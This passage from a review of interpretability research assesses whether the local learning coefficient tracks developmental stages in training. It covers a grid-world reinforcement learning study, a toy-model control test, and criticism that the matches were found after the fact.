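The evidence so far comes from networks trained on correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tested the method on reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. The agent has to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average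 reward and the agent's average reward.

There are only 14,520 possible starting positions, so they could calculate regret exactly and compare each agent's choices with those of an idealised policy. Most agents passed through three phases:

- The agent moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
- The agent heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it is on the way.
- The agent goes straight to the cheese.

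Checkpoints were assigned to phases by the distance between the agent's policy and each idealised policy, so the phases don't depend on λ̂, which was then estimated at six checkpoints per phase for 25 agents.

| Phase | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves up or left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Towards the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

These differences are large compared with the spread between runs, and regret fell at each transition as λ̂ rose. The low first value also makes sense, because an agent that moves up or left at random ignores the cheese, so the weights that process the cheese's position should matter little. Elliott and colleagues chose the training settings to get as many runs as possible with two transitions, so the results don't show how often such clean phases occur. With some other settings, the agents skipped the middle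 phase.

Overall weight growth doesn't explain the jumps, because the weight norm rose steadily from 70 to 77. λ̂ also isn't just a linear function of regret, because in 23 runs with all three phases, the change in λ̂ per unit of regret differed between the first and second transitions by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001). λ̂ could still be a curved function of regret.

Elliott and colleagues addressed that possibility better by repeating the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. On those episodes the second and third policies are both optimal, so they have zero regret. The transition between them was still often visible as a spike in λ̂ or a sudden change in its slope, although the estimates were much noisier. So λ̂ can reflect a change in policy that doesn't change the regret used to estimate it.

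During the third phase, λ̂ drifted down in every run while the agent's behaviour barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. The decline could also come from the agent becoming more confident in the same moves.

Training each agent took about 3 GPU-hours, while sampling to estimate the local learning coefficient took about 5 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or 90 for an agent's 18 checkpoints.

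### A test where nothing happens

The network was known to change in all these experiments, so they don't show how much λ̂ moves when the network doesn't change. A 2026 forum post reports a test of this in a toy model that compresses sparse inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them, much like the hexagon and pentagon model discussed earlier. The expected event is a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how many dimensions the matrix uses.

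The author trained the model from 20 random starting points with identical settings. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clear plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got stuck at a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, λ̂ at the jump was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points of the same run.

The author then varied the sparsity, which is the probability that an input feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3 the model keeps two features and has no transition, but λ̂ drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the sparsity used for the 20 runs. At least in this model, this undermines treating drift in λ̂ as a sign that circuits are forming.

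The drift in λ̂ may come mostly from a change in the steepness of the loss, with little change in λ. Each feature is present 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7, so a squared error that depends on one feature is about 2.3 times as steep at the lower sparsity. If most directions are shallow compared with γ/(nβ), this alone would make λ̂ respond about 2.3 times as strongly to the same change in the weights.

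The test does not overturn the finding that λ̂ is raised at a clean jump, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from only about five of the 20 runs. If λ̂ at the jump were equally likely to be above or below its typical value, it would be above in all five runs about 3% of the time. The jump also comes late in training, so if λ̂ was drifting upwards, it would be higher there than at most random points even if the jump had no effect. Comparing the jump with nearby checkpoints would avoid this problem.

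The post covers one very small model, so it is weak evidence of how often λ̂ would drift in a transformer without a transition. It is still a strong reason to include a control run in which nothing should happen, and to use many starting points. Hoogland and colleagues had five consistent runs, which is reassuring for their two models, but five runs of the toy model, each with a 25% chance of a clean jump, would include no clean jump about 24% of the time.

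### Matches found after the fact

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence for the learning coefficient is "largely retrospective". Researchers find changes in λ̂ after training has finished, then match them to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used λ̂ to predict a transition before it happened.

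The objection matters less for dividing a finished run into stages, because that doesn't require a forecast. But choosing the matching events afterwards is still a problem. If each measurement of behaviour has a 10% chance of changing near a given plateau by accident, the chance that at least one of ten independent measurements does so is 65%.

Hoogland and colleagues partly avoid this problem because earlier work had already described induction heads and the order in which language models learn simple patterns, and because they report the two stages for which they found no match. Elliott and colleagues avoid it more fully because they defined their phases by the agent's policy. Wang and colleagues also classified attention heads by behaviour before comparing the heads' curves over training.

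The problem is harder in large models. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied λ̂ and related methods to models with up to 9 billion weights, but without an independently identified mechanism to compare the results with. Ji and colleagues tried to fill this gap by studying Pythia-1B, where changes in λ̂ corresponded poorly to changes in the components that performed the task.

A test that makes its predictions in advance would need fairly little compute on small models. Researchers could use one training run to fix the sampler settings, the rule for finding plateaus and the list of behavioural measurements. They would then estimate λ̂ throughout new training runs and record a prediction at each plateau before measuring behaviour. The predictions would need error bars because, as Barez and colleagues note, most runs of the same model gain their abilities at similar stages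 but some differ substantially. The score should count both hits and false alarms, including false alarms on control runs with no transition.
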